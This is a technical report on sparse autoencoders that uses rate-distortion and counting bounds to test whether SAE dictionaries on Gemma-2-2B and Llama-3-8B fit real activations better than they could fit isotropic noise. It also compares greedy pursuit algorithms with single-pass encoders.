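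There are Bᵏ possible sums. By Shannon's rate-distortion theorem, approximating isotropic Gaussian noise with error ε² requires at least about (1/ε)^d different approximations, however they are chosen. Venkataramanan and Tatikonda prove that sums of random columns achieve this limit. For any rate above this limit, the probability that at least one sum is close enough tends to 1 as d grows. A conventional random codebook would have to store exponentially many vectors in d, whereas the matrix has only polynomially many columns.

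Venkataramanan and Tatikonda's proof has to account for sums that share atoms. The standard method compares the square of the average number of good sums with the average of the squared number. For errors above about 0.2, this comparison fails close to the limit, because a few atypical matrices have columns that align unusually well with the vector. These matrices have so many good sums that they dominate the second average. Venkataramanan and Tatikonda solve this by counting only good sums that come with a typical number of other good sums. Earlier work had already dealt with smaller errors.

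The theorem lets k/d shrink slowly as d grows, with k of order d/log d, so it doesn't strictly cover a fixed k/d. The limit itself is still a useful comparison. Setting Bᵏ = (1/ε)^d gives

m/d = (k/d) · (1/ε)^(d/k)

At an error of 0.1, this is 63 atoms per dimension for k/d = 0.2, 10,000 for 0.1 and 5 × 10⁸ for 0.05. These are close to the figures from Theorem 4, although that theorem allows any coefficients and has a different proof. These dictionaries evidently represent vectors mainly through the choice of atoms, and adjusting the coefficients adds little.

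*Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis* (Nakanishi-Ohno, Obuchi and colleagues, 2015) uses the replica method from statistical physics to calculate the error when a Gaussian vector is approximated with the best possible set of k atoms from an unrestricted Gaussian dictionary. It finds that for large dictionaries the squared error falls in proportion to (m/d)^(−2k/(d−k)), so the required m/d grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d/k−1), as before. The replica method isn't rigorous, but the paper's more general predictions agreed with numerical searches in up to 50 dimensions at an overcompleteness of 2.

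### The cost of non-negative coefficients

Mulayoff and Michaeli allow negative coefficients, while most SAEs don't. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the three common designs, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, all force coefficients to be non-negative. This difference could have answered the charge of triviality, since a network that can only add atoms has fewer options than one that can also subtract them.

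Requiring nonnegative coefficients at most doubles the number of atoms needed, as it does with one atom at a time. Adding the opposite −a of every atom a in the original dictionary turns a coefficient of −3 on a into a coefficient of 3 on −a, with the same k and the same error. At k/d = 0.2 and ε² = 0.1, 108 atoms per dimension are then enough, compared with 54 without the restriction. Halving k increases the number far more.

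Trained SAEs seem to lose at least some capacity by requiring non-negative coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which they say halves the dictionary's capacity in practice. Zhu and colleagues argue that non-negativity splits a concept with two poles, such as male and female, into separate atoms. Their alternative keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. When they compared sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", a single atom had a positive coefficient for one and a negative coefficient for the other. Their SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across four language models. We would expect this if allowing negative coefficients works like adding atoms,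 but it doesn't show that the gain equals doubling the number of atoms.

### A random dictionary the size of a trained one

Suppose we apply the block construction at the size of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, with k = 576, a quarter of their 2,304 dimensions. Each of the 576 blocks has four coordinates and 128 atoms, which make 64 opposite pairs. For an error of 0.15, roughly that of the trained SAEs on real activations, Theorem 4 requires only about 41 pairs per block. With 64, the average error on isotropic noise works out to about 0.10. At this k, a non-negative sparse fit with an error of 0.15 gives no information about the data, because a random dictionary of the same size would fit almost any vector that well.

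However, the trained SAEs use between 80 and 320 atoms. With k = 192, the same construction has 12 coordinates and 192 opposite pairs in each block, and it only guarantees an error of at most about 0.48 on isotropic noise. To guarantee 0.15, Theorem 4 would require about 11,500 pairs per dimension, and this dictionary has only 16. A dictionary of the same size might still succeed if its atoms were arranged better than in blocks. Settling whether one could would require an upper limit on what any dictionary of that size can fit.

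An SAE's single-pass encoder might also miss the good sets of atoms, which would weaken the charge in practice. Concentrated data would strengthen it, because the d in these formulas is the number of dimensions that the vectors actually occupy. Suppose, for illustration, that the activations lay in an 800-dimensional subspace of the 2,304 dimensions and were isotropic within it. Then k = 160 would be a fifth of d, and about 38,000 atoms with non-negative coefficients, roughly half the size of the dictionary, would be enough for an error of 0.15. So a dictionary that came nowhere near this error on isotropic noise in the full space could still reach it easily on noise confined to fewer directions.

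## Greedy pursuit over very large dictionaries

There are about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 160 atoms from 73,728, so nobody can find a good set for a vector by trying them all, even if the dictionary contains one. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) notes that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Greedy algorithms avoid this search by choosing one atom at a time. This approach suggests a simple argument for the triviality charge, which is that if a single atom always removes a small share of the remaining error, enough atoms should remove nearly all of it.

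### Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

Matching pursuit keeps track of a residual, the part of the vector x that it has not yet represented. At the start, the residual is x itself. With atoms of unit length, each round has two steps:

1. Compute the residual's inner product with every atom and choose the atom with the largest one, ignoring signs.
2. Multiply the chosen atom by its inner product and subtract the result from the residual.

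If the inner product is c, the residual's squared length falls by c², so the error never rises. If the coefficients can't be negative, the algorithm chooses the largest positive inner product instead.

Suppose x = (3, 4), the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the coefficients can't be negative. The inner products with x are 3, 4 and 4.95, so matching pursuit chooses the diagonal atom first. This leaves a residual of (−0.5, 0.5) and a relative squared error of 0.02. The inner products with the residual are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it next chooses (0, 1) with a coefficient of 0.5, which leaves a residual of (−0.5, 0) and an error of 0.01. No atom now has a positive inner product with the residual, so the algorithm stops. The same two atoms would fit x exactly with coefficients of 4.24 and 1, but matching pursuit doesn't find this fit because it never revises a coefficient.

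After each choice, orthogonal matching pursuit refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares, which makes the residual perpendicular to each of those atoms. In the example, it reaches zero error after two rounds. Refitting is slow on the chips that run neural networks, so Google DeepMind used gradient pursuit, a variant that replaces the full refit with one gradient step per round.

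Refitting doesn't help if the algorithm has chosen the wrong atoms. Suppose x = (1, 1, 0) and the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3. The two axis atoms fit x exactly. The third atom's inner product with x is 1.33, compared with 1 for each axis atom, so both algorithms choose it first. With k = 2, orthogonal matching pursuit then ends with an error of 0.1, whichever axis atom it adds.

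### Repeating a small gain

Jeong and Kim prove their main theorem by repeating matching pursuit's basic step. Suppose that, for every vector, some atom in the dictionary leaves at most a fraction D of it as error. The residual after one round is also a vector, so some atom reduces the error to at most D² of the original. After k rounds, the error is at most Dᵏ. The same bound applies in each round, even as the residual gets shorter, because the coefficients can shrink with it.

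When d is large, the best error that one of m atoms can achieve is, as before, about m^(−2/d). A covering lemma by Wyner shows that some dictionary achieves this for every vector, so k rounds achieve

ε² ≈ m^(−2k/d)

Their Theorem 1 states this as a limit. If log m grows at least in proportion to d, there are dictionaries whose worst error over all vectors satisfies

limsup [log ε² + (2k log m)/d] ≤ 0

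as d grows. The constant of proportionality can be as small as one likes. Jeong and Kim conclude that every signal is "essentially sparse" in such a dictionary, and they suggest k = log log d as an example. No single atom has to do much. If m = 2^(d/100), one atom leaves 98.6% of the squared length, but 160 rounds leave only 11%.

They also prove that, for bounded k, no dictionary of that size can achieve a lower average error in the limit. They describe the result as a theoretical justification for matching pursuit and similar algorithms, but caution that the dictionary's size is exponential in d and that single atoms must represent all vectors uniformly well.

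The first caveat is that the theorem keeps (log m)/d fixed as d grows, so the number of atoms m must grow exponentially with d. This requirement is easy to underestimate, because m = 2^(d/100) is only about 8.6 million atoms when d = 2,304, fewer than in the largest SAEs. At d = 10,000, it is about 10³⁰. A dictionary with a fixed number of atoms per dimension doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because (log m)/d tends to zero. For such dictionaries, the formula m^(−2k/d) is an extrapolation.

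### Why the formula fails for smaller dictionaries

A random dictionary the size of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs has m = 73,728 atoms in d = 2,304 dimensions. The squared inner product between a random atom and an isotropic unit vector averages 1/d, or 0.04%. The largest of m such values is about 2 ln m / d, or 1%. If every round removed that share of the remaining squared norm, 160 rounds would leave 21%.

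This is impossible. Counting the possible sets of atoms, as Mulayoff and Michaeli do, shows that any dictionary of this size leaves at least about 27% of a typical isotropic vector. The average gain is slightly below 1% even in the first round, at about 0.87%, but repeating that gain would still leave only 25%, which is below the minimum.

The mistake is to treat each residual as a new random vector. In the first round, the algorithm compares every atom with x and chooses the best match, atom a. Every remaining atom therefore matches x less well than a did. And since the first round removes only about 1% of x's squared length, the residual still points in almost the same direction as x. The inner product of another atom b with the residual is

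⟨b, x⟩ − ⟨a, x⟩⟨a, b⟩

Random atoms are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the second term is small. The atom picked in the second round is therefore usually one of the next-best matches from the first, and it gains less than the best of 73,728 newly drawn atoms would. The 160th-best match to the original vector x captures only about 0.4% of x's squared length. As the residual turns away from x, other atoms start to match it better, but not fast enough to keep the gain at 1% in every round.

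The formula also counts each set of atoms many times, because it treats all mᵏ ordered choices as different even though the order doesn't change the sum. With k = 160, each set has 160! orders, or about 5 × 10²⁸⁴, so the choice conveys 1,641 bits rather than 2,587. This correction doesn't affect Jeong and Kim's theorem, because k! is negligible compared with a number of atoms that is exponential in d.

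The gain does repeat if each round has fresh atoms. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) describes an encoder for sparse regression codes that goes through the sections of the matrix in order, choosing one column from each to approximate what is left. When the columns are random, those in the next section are independent of the current residual. But the dictionary would need 11.8 million atoms to give each of 160 rounds its own 73,728. Dividing the original 73,728 among the rounds gives each about 461, and the formula then predicts an error of 43%.

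A companion paper, also titled *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012), emphasises that this successive refinement is a property of the algorithm, not of the code. An encoder that searches exhaustively for the best sum can use the same kind of matrix with equal coefficients for all sections.

Jeong and Kim's proof doesn't need fresh atoms because, under their second caveat, single atoms cover every direction well, including the direction of every residual, however it arose. We can reverse their argument to show that no dictionary of 73,728 atoms can capture 1% of every vector in 2,304 dimensions with a single atom chosen for that vector. If one could, matching pursuit would leave at most 20% after 160 rounds, contradicting the limit of about 27%. A random dictionary may have an atom that captures nearly 1% of a typical vector, but it must lack such an atom for some other vectors.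 Matching pursuit turns typical vectors into residuals that the remaining atoms fit less well.

### Simulations on Gaussian noise

Mulayoff and Michaeli used orthogonal matching pursuit as the greedy algorithm in their simulations on Gaussian noise. At their settings of d = 1,600, k = 320 and an error of 0.1, the formula m^(−2k/d) predicts that 316 atoms are enough, fewer than the 320 that each sum may use. Reaching that error with 316 atoms is also impossible because they span at most 316 of the 1,600 dimensions, and so capture at most about 20% of a typical isotropic vector.

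The jump from failure to success was sharp because, in high dimensions, the share captured varies little between noise vectors, so nearly all of them reach the required 90% at about the same dictionary size. For each dimension, a further simulation added atoms until at least 99% of attempts succeeded. In high dimensions, the resulting dictionary size also fell between the theoretical bounds of about 2.2 and 54 atoms per dimension.

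Mulayoff and Michaeli caution that these success rates underestimate what is possible, because both the random atoms and the greedy search are suboptimal. A successful search proves that a sparse representation exists, but one may also exist when the search fails. In a smaller simulation with d = 100, they tested the restrictions used in their proof, which were arranging the atoms in blocks and allowing only one atom from each block. Each restriction moderately increased the number of atoms needed.

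Choosing all the atoms in a single pass gives a much larger error on the same noise. Suppose the dictionary has 54 atoms per dimension, and we take the 320 atoms with the largest inner products with x and give them the best possible coefficients. For random atoms, the calculated error is about 0.28, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit reaches 0.1. The single pass does worse because its atoms all point partly towards x and overlap with one another. An iterative search can therefore greatly reduce the error even when the data are noise and the atoms are random.

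### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

An SAE's encoder also chooses its atoms in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortised solution to sparse coding. This means training produces a fast rule for choosing coefficients, which replaces solving a new optimisation problem for each activation. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best code for every activation.

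Google DeepMind's team kept the atoms of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit. For a one-layer language model, they put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much of its predictive performance remained. With the same number of active atoms, k, gradient pursuit generally preserved significantly more performance than the original encoders. They saw similar results in larger models.

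This gain shows that the encoder's error overstates the error that the dictionary could achieve. It isn't evidence for the atoms, because they were the same in both cases. But when the same team kept the search fixed and used a random dictionary of the same size, gradient pursuit performed "very poorly". The trained atoms were therefore better suited to these activations than random ones, and the search alone was not responsible for the good fit.

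Among trained dictionaries tested with the same method, the best came from an SAE that used about 99 atoms per input. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the search could use only a few atoms, so the number of atoms active during training is a poor guide to how sparsely a dictionary can represent activations.

Changing the search also changes which atoms are active. For one atom, the encoder and gradient pursuit gave highly correlated coefficients when the atom was strongly active, but barely correlated ones when it was weakly active. The team manually inspected a few atoms and found no obvious difference in how interpretable they were. The sparsity comparison may somewhat favour gradient pursuit, since SAE encoders often produce many small coefficients that increase k without improving the reconstruction much.

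### When a sparse code really exists

An SAE's encoder can fail to find the correct sparse code even when one exists. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for m features of which at most k are active, with k at least 2. A suitable linear map compresses the features into d dimensions, where d is smaller than m but large enough for compressed sensing to recover them up to their signs. An encoder consisting of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must still have a nonzero amortisation gap. Its m values before the nonlinearity are all linear functions of the same d numbers, which leaves too little freedom to produce every possible sparse code.

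One experiment used synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. When the true dictionary was supplied, an iterative search starting from the SAE's coefficients came closest to the true ones, so the better search made the coefficients more accurate as well as reducing the error.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods, each with 16,896 atoms, on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small. One was an ordinary SAE, another had an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and the third used 100 steps of iterative optimisation. They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o explain each atom from examples and another use the explanation to predict when the atom would be active.

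| Encoder | Error | Average active atoms | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

After negligible coefficients were discarded, the iterative method used about half as many atoms as the ordinary SAE, but its error was higher. Each method learned its own dictionary, so these differences could come from the atoms, the search, or both. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge they had not optimised the iterative method for experiments of this size.

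They argue that the high score for the encoder with a hidden layer refutes the assumption that interpretability requires a simple encoder. The score does count against the idea that stronger encoders necessarily find unintelligible atoms. But it doesn't answer Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that the network cannot access, since an atom could be easy to explain even if the network doesn't use it. Google DeepMind's team take this worry seriously, and prefer to apply the search to a dictionary that an ordinary SAE has already learned.

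### Learning the atoms by pursuit

Other researchers have also used matching pursuit during training, so that the atoms adapt to the search. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, whose encoder runs one round of matching pursuit per layer. On four vision models, with 25 atoms per dimension, MP-SAE explained more variance than standard SAEs at comparable sparsity. Its error also fell steadily as it ran more rounds after training, while SAEs trained to keep a fixed number of atoms could get worse when that number changed.

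Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a smaller test on images of handwritten digits. With k = 10, MP-SAE's error kept falling as they added atoms, while the errors of the single-pass SAEs levelled off, evidently because their encoders couldn't exploit the larger dictionaries. Across the whole dictionary, MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it chose for any given image overlapped less. A single-pass encoder has trouble with similar atoms because they all respond to the same input. Matching pursuit subtracts the first atom's contribution before choosing the next, so it can keep similar atoms in the dictionary without using them together.

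The lower errors could therefore come from a better search, from atoms that suit the search, or both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the atoms more directly in an experiment with 20 known features arranged in a two-level tree. When features at the same level overlapped little, MP-SAE was the only method tested that recovered the structure both within and between levels. This suggests that its atoms suit data with that kind of hierarchy. The paper warns that MP-SAE's assumptions may suit flat or entangled features poorly, and that a greedy search may not find the best overall solution.

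Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use matching pursuit to build a dictionary out of activations. They run it with the current dictionary and add the activations that it approximates worst. This resembles copying the data, except that it skips activations the existing atoms already represent well. On isotropic noise, a small dictionary would fit almost every new vector badly, so the method would keep adding atoms. If the dictionary can stop growing early and still fit fresh activations well, the activations must have structure that the noise lacks. This would be evidence about the data rather than the particular atoms chosen, since other activations might have served equally well.

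The limits of single-pass encoders also make it harder to interpret experiments that train SAEs on noise. For 160 atoms chosen in one pass from 73,728 random ones, the same calculation as before gives an error of about 0.54 on isotropic noise, roughly twice the theoretical minimum of 0.27 for any dictionary of that size. Training might narrow the difference, but an SAE's poor result on noise could still partly reflect its encoder. Gao and colleagues found that noise is harder for SAEs to model, but we can't tell from this how much of the difficulty would remain with a better search. Measuring that would require running the same iterative search on both the activations and the noise.

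## Counting what a dictionary of a given size can fit

Counting the sets of k atoms in a dictionary of m atoms gives a limit on how well k atoms can represent isotropic noise. The limit holds for any choice of the m atoms, even with a perfect search. A failed search for a sparse fit to noise is weaker evidence against the triviality charge, because a better search or a better dictionary of the same size might have succeeded. If an SAE fits activations better than the counting limit, the charge is wrong about that SAE, at least for isotropic noise.

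The argument uses only the number of sets of k atoms and the chance that one given set fits a random vector. If their product is far below 1, hardly any random vector has a set that fits it.

### From one set of atoms to all of them

Write s for k/d. One set of k atoms captures a share s of an isotropic vector on average and leaves 1 − s. Suppose we want an error ε² smaller than 1 − s. The share inside the set's subspace must then be (1 − ε²)/s times its average, and the share outside must be only ε²/(1 − s) times its average. Mulayoff and Michaeli use a known tail bound for how rarely this happens:

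P(one set fits) ≤ ((1 − ε²)/s)^(k/2) · (ε²/(1 − s))^((d−k)/2)

The first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1. When k is much smaller than d, the second has by far the larger exponent, so the probability is tiny. A more compact way to write the same bound is exp{−(d/2)K}, where

K = (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/ε²) + s ln(s/(1 − ε²))

K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the distributions describe two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability 1 − s and one with probability ε². K is zero when the required error equals the average error, and it grows as the required error shrinks.

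The number of sets of k atoms is less than (em/k)^k, which equals exp{k(ln(m/k) + 1)}. The chance that at least one set fits can't exceed the sum of the chances for each set, so

P(some set fits) ≤ exp{k(ln(m/k) + 1) − (d/2)K}

Different sets share atoms, which complicated the proofs that good dictionaries exist. Sharing doesn't invalidate the count here, because overlap between the sets can only make the sum too large. The formula depends only on d, m, k and ε², not on how the atoms are arranged, so it applies to the best possible dictionary as well as to a random one.

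For d = 100, k = 20 and ε² = 0.1, a given set of 20 atoms fits a noise vector with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³², as calculated earlier. A dictionary of 100 atoms has about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets, so at most about four noise vectors in 10¹¹ have a set that fits. With 5,400 atoms, the probabilities for all the sets add up to far more than 1, so the bound no longer limits how many noise vectors have a set that fits.

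Mulayoff and Michaeli's Theorem 3 gives the general result. As d grows with k/d and m/d fixed, even the best dictionary's chance of fitting an isotropic vector tends to 0 if m/d is below

(1/e) · √((1 − s)^(1/s−1) / (1 − ε²)) · s^(3/2) · (1/ε)^(1/s−1)

Their Theorem 1 uses the same expression for dictionaries that must fit every vector. If the total area of the regions covered by the sets is smaller than the sphere's area, some vector lies outside all of them. This argument holds for any d, without taking a limit.

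At an error of 0.1, the impossibility theorem and the existence theorem for random dictionaries leave this gap:

| k/d | Noise is out of reach below (atoms per dimension) | Enough for almost all noise (atoms per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.4 million | 8.5 × 10⁸ |

The two columns differ by factors of roughly 25, 50 and 100. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that this factor grows only in proportion to d/k, while both columns grow exponentially in d/k. We therefore don't know exactly where success begins, but the uncertainty is small compared with the table's range.

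### The counting ratio

Whether the bound excludes a fit depends on which of the two terms in its exponent is larger. Their ratio is a convenient summary:

ρ = k(ln(m/k) + 1) / ((d/2)K)

The literature has no standard name for ρ, so this report calls it the "counting ratio". Its numerator is a slight overestimate of the log of the number of sets. Its denominator is the negative log of the probability that one set fits.

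If ρ is below 1, the chance that a dictionary of this size fits an isotropic vector is at most exp{−(1 − ρ)(d/2)K}. For SAEs on language models, (d/2)K is often above 1,000, so the chance can be tiny even when ρ is only slightly below 1. For example, with (d/2)K = 1,756 and ρ = 0.98, it is below 10⁻¹⁵.

A ρ above 1 means only that the count doesn't rule out success, which could still be impossible. Showing that noise would fit requires an existence theorem. At an error of 0.1, the guarantee for random dictionaries starts at a ρ of about 1.9 when k/d is 0.2 and about 1.4 when k/d is 0.1. Between 1 and those values, neither the count nor the guarantee determines whether noise fits.

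ρ depends only on k/d, m/d and ε², so multiplying d, m and k by the same factor leaves it unchanged. With these fixed, a larger d only makes the transition around ρ = 1 sharper. In high dimensions, a small change in ρ around 1 turns a bound that excludes nothing into one that excludes nearly all noise.

### The same limit in bits

Work on removing noise from signals gives another proof of nearly the same limit. In *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006) study the effect of replacing a noisy signal with its best k-sparse approximation. This removes noise only if the dictionary represents the signal well and the noise badly, so they needed to know how well any dictionary can represent noise. The triviality charge is that a dictionary can fit everything, and such a dictionary would be useless for denoising because it would reproduce the noise too.

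They consider a Gaussian vector whose coordinates are independent and have variance σ². For every dictionary of m atoms, the average squared error satisfies

E‖x − x̂‖² / (dσ²) ≥ (1 − s) · s^(s/(1−s)) · C(m,k)^(−2/(d−k))

where C(m,k) is the number of sets of k atoms. The left side is the share of the variance that the approximation misses, so it is directly comparable to 1 minus an SAE's explained variance. The bound also holds if the vector has a nonzero mean. An SAE therefore couldn't get around it by adding a fixed vector to every reconstruction.

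Jeong and Kim restate the bound as a limit for large d and prove it by counting the bits needed to describe the approximation. They express the approximation in k perpendicular directions that span the chosen atoms, then round each of its k coordinates to a grid. Anyone with the dictionary can rebuild the rounded approximation from the set of chosen atoms and the k rounded coordinates. The rounding error is perpendicular to the residual, so the total squared error is the sum of the two squared errors. Shannon's rate-distortion theorem gives the fewest bits that can describe a random vector with that total error, so describing the set and the rounded coordinates must take at least that many bits.

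Real-valued coefficients don't remove this limit, even though a real number can hold unlimited information, because extra digits only improve the approximation inside the k-dimensional subspace. Once the rounding error is small compared with the residual outside the subspace, more digits barely reduce the total error. Reducing the residual requires a better subspace, and the dictionary has only finitely many to choose from.

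Setting ρ = 1 and solving for ε² gives almost the same formula as Fletcher and colleagues'. The two differ by a factor of (1 − ε²)^(−s/(1−s)), which is close to 1 when s is small, and by the slight overcount of the sets. *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames* also derives a limit on average error that applies to any dictionary, for vectors with complex-valued coordinates.

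Fletcher and colleagues compared their bound with simulations for k = 1 and k = 2, using random atoms and atoms spread as far apart as possible. The bound held in every case, and the errors fell at about the predicted rate as m grew. Random atoms did almost as well as well-separated ones. The cases were small because finding the best set of atoms takes so much computation, but they suggest that arranging the atoms carefully does little to improve the approximation of noise.

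A stronger version of the theorem replaces the number of sets with the entropy of the choice of set, the average number of bits that the choice conveys. The entropy is smaller than log₂ C(m,k) unless noise vectors use all sets equally often. The minimum error therefore rises if some combinations of atoms are much more common than others, and a dictionary has to spread its use over nearly all combinations to come close to the limit.

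### A real SAE and a synthetic test

Korznikov and colleagues report scores for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and for SAEs on synthetic vectors with known features. They built each synthetic vector by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The two kinds of dictionary are equally overcomplete, but the counting argument leads to opposite conclusions about them.

| | SAE on Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Synthetic test |
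|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 2,304 | 100 |
| Atoms m | 73,728 | 3,200 |
| Active atoms k | 160 | 20 |
| m/d | 32 | 32 |
| s = k/d | 0.069 | 0.2 |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| ε² | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| K | 1.524 | 0.558 |
| (d/2)K | 1,756 | 27.9 |
| k(ln(m/k) + 1) | 1,141 | 121.5 |
| Counting ratio ρ | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Ceiling on isotropic noise | 73% | 97% |

The ceiling in the last row is the explained variance at which ρ reaches 1, and no dictionary of that size can do appreciably better on isotropic noise.

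For the Gemma SAE, the exponent is 1,141 − 1,756 = −615. No matter which 73,728 atoms it uses, it can represent fewer than one in 10²⁶⁷ isotropic vectors with an error of 0.15 or less. On average, it can explain at most about 73% of their variance. The counting ratio gives a minimum error of 27%, and Fletcher and colleagues' formula gives 26%.

The shortfall can also be measured in bits. Describing isotropic noise this accurately takes about 3,150 bits. The tail bound implies that the coefficients can account for about 620 of them, or roughly four per active atom. The choice of which atoms are active would have to supply the remaining 2,530 or so, but it supplies only 1,641.

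A random dictionary of this size reaches about 46% on noise when its atoms are chosen in a single pass. The best achievable score is between 46% and 73%, and probably well below 73%. The Gemma SAE's 85% is above that range. So the damaging version of the triviality objection, that dictionaries in use would fit anything equally well, is false for this SAE if "anything" includes isotropic noise.

Noise would easily pass the synthetic test. At an error of 0.29 and k/d = 0.2, the existence theorem for random dictionaries requires about 6 atoms per dimension, or 12 if the coefficients can't be negative, and the SAEs had 32. The theorem is for large d, so the result needs checking at d = 100. With 32 atoms per dimension arranged in blocks of five coordinates, and non-negative coefficients, random atoms explain about 84% of isotropic noise on average.

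This isn't surprising, since the 100 coordinate axes alone capture about 65% if negative coefficients are allowed. An SAE in this test would have to explain more than 97% before we could use the counting argument to distinguish its data from noise. A score of 71% therefore couldn't show that an SAE had found the 3,200 true directions, and most of the SAEs with that score had found few of them.

The synthetic test copied the overcompleteness of real SAEs but not their sparsity. To match the Gemma SAE's sparsity, a test with 100 dimensions and 3,200 atoms should make each vector a sum of about 7 directions instead of 20. At an explained variance of 0.85, ρ would be about 0.66. A good fit in such a test would at least have been evidence that the vectors weren't noise.

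### Why k/d matters more than m

Starting from the Gemma SAE, we can halve or double one quantity at a time and keep the others fixed:

| Change | ρ | Ceiling on noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 73% |
| m halved | 0.59 | 70% |
| m doubled | 0.71 | 76% |
| k halved | 0.32 | 50% |
| k doubled | 1.43 | 92% |
| d halved | 1.58 | 94% |
| d doubled | 0.29 | 47% |
| ε² halved | 0.46 | 73% |
| ε² doubled | 1.11 | 73% |

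The number of atoms has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling m adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to a term of 7.13, which increases ρ by 10%. In Fletcher and colleagues' formula, the minimum error is roughly proportional to m^(−2k/(d−k)), so at these values of k and d, doubling the dictionary reduces it by only about a tenth, from 27% to 24%.

Doubling k to 320 nearly doubles the log of the number of sets. It also makes each set more likely to fit, since a set with twice as many atoms captures twice as much of a random vector on average. Together, these effects lower K from 1.52 to 1.25. Halving d has a similar effect because it also doubles k/d.

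Raising ρ to 1 at an error of 0.15 would require increasing k from 160 to about 237 or, if k stayed at 160, enlarging the dictionary to about 3.4 million atoms, 47 times as many as it has. Either change would only mean that the count no longer rules out success, not that the dictionary would succeed.

A dictionary's size is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its fit. More atoms make any fit easier, but an SAE with 256 atoms per dimension and k/d = 0.03 is much further from fitting noise than one with 32 atoms per dimension and k/d = 0.2.

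The error ε² has an intermediate effect. Doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 raises ρ above 1, so an explained variance of 0.70 would not have distinguished the same SAE's data from noise.

### Other SAEs with the same overcompleteness

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 160 on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions. They kept 32 atoms per dimension in both cases. With the synthetic test included, the published scores give:

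| Data | k/d | Explained variance | Ceiling on noise | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.039 | 0.805 | 54% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.069 | 0.887 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.069 | 0.85 | 73% | 0.65 |
| Synthetic vectors | 0.2 | 0.71 | 97% | 4.4 |

All four rows have the same m/d, yet ρ varies tenfold. By this measure, the Llama SAE's fit is the hardest to get by chance, even though it has a lower explained variance than either Gemma SAE. It uses the same number of atoms to represent a vector with nearly twice as many dimensions.

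ρ compares each fit with one particular kind of noise, so ranking the dictionaries by ρ does not rank them by quality. Llama's activations at that layer might just have more unevenly distributed variance, which would make them easier to fit for reasons unrelated to features.

By the same calculation, an SAE could lose its advantage over noise as researchers relax its sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, the ceiling on the share of variance explained for noise is 50% at k = 80, 73% at k = 160 and 92% at k = 320, so an SAE with 320 active atoms would need to explain more than 92% of the variance to exceed it. Increasing k to improve reconstruction therefore also raises the score that noise might achieve, and beyond some point the improvement is no longer evidence against the triviality charge.

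### From isotropic noise to activations

One difficulty in applying the ceiling to real activations is that longer vectors count more in explained variance, whereas the theorems of Mulayoff and Michaeli concern the relative error of each vector. The difference is negligible for isotropic noise in high dimensions because nearly all vectors have about the same length, but the lengths of activations can vary much more. If one activation in 100 is ten times as long as the others, these rare vectors contribute about half of the total squared length. An SAE that reconstructs them perfectly and explains 70% of the rest would have an explained variance of about 85%, although its fit to 99% of the activations would be below the ceiling of 73%. Reporting the distribution of the relative error across tokens would show whether this is happening.

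Another difficulty is that k varies between tokens in two of the designs behind the scores above. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active atoms, and JumpReLU uses a threshold to decide which atoms are active. Varying k wouldn't help on noise. If half the noise vectors got 80 atoms and the other half 240, the average of the two ceilings would be about 68%, lower than the 73% for 160 atoms each. But activations differ in how hard they are to represent, and an SAE can use more atoms for the ones that contribute most of the variance. If those typically get 320 atoms, their ceiling is 92%. The values of ρ for these SAEs are therefore approximate, and an SAE that uses exactly k atoms for every token would allow a cleaner comparison.

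The ceiling also applies only to vectors drawn after the atoms are fixed. A dictionary could exceed it on training vectors by copying some of them as atoms, but these SAEs had thousands of training tokens per atom, so copying could account for very little of their scores.

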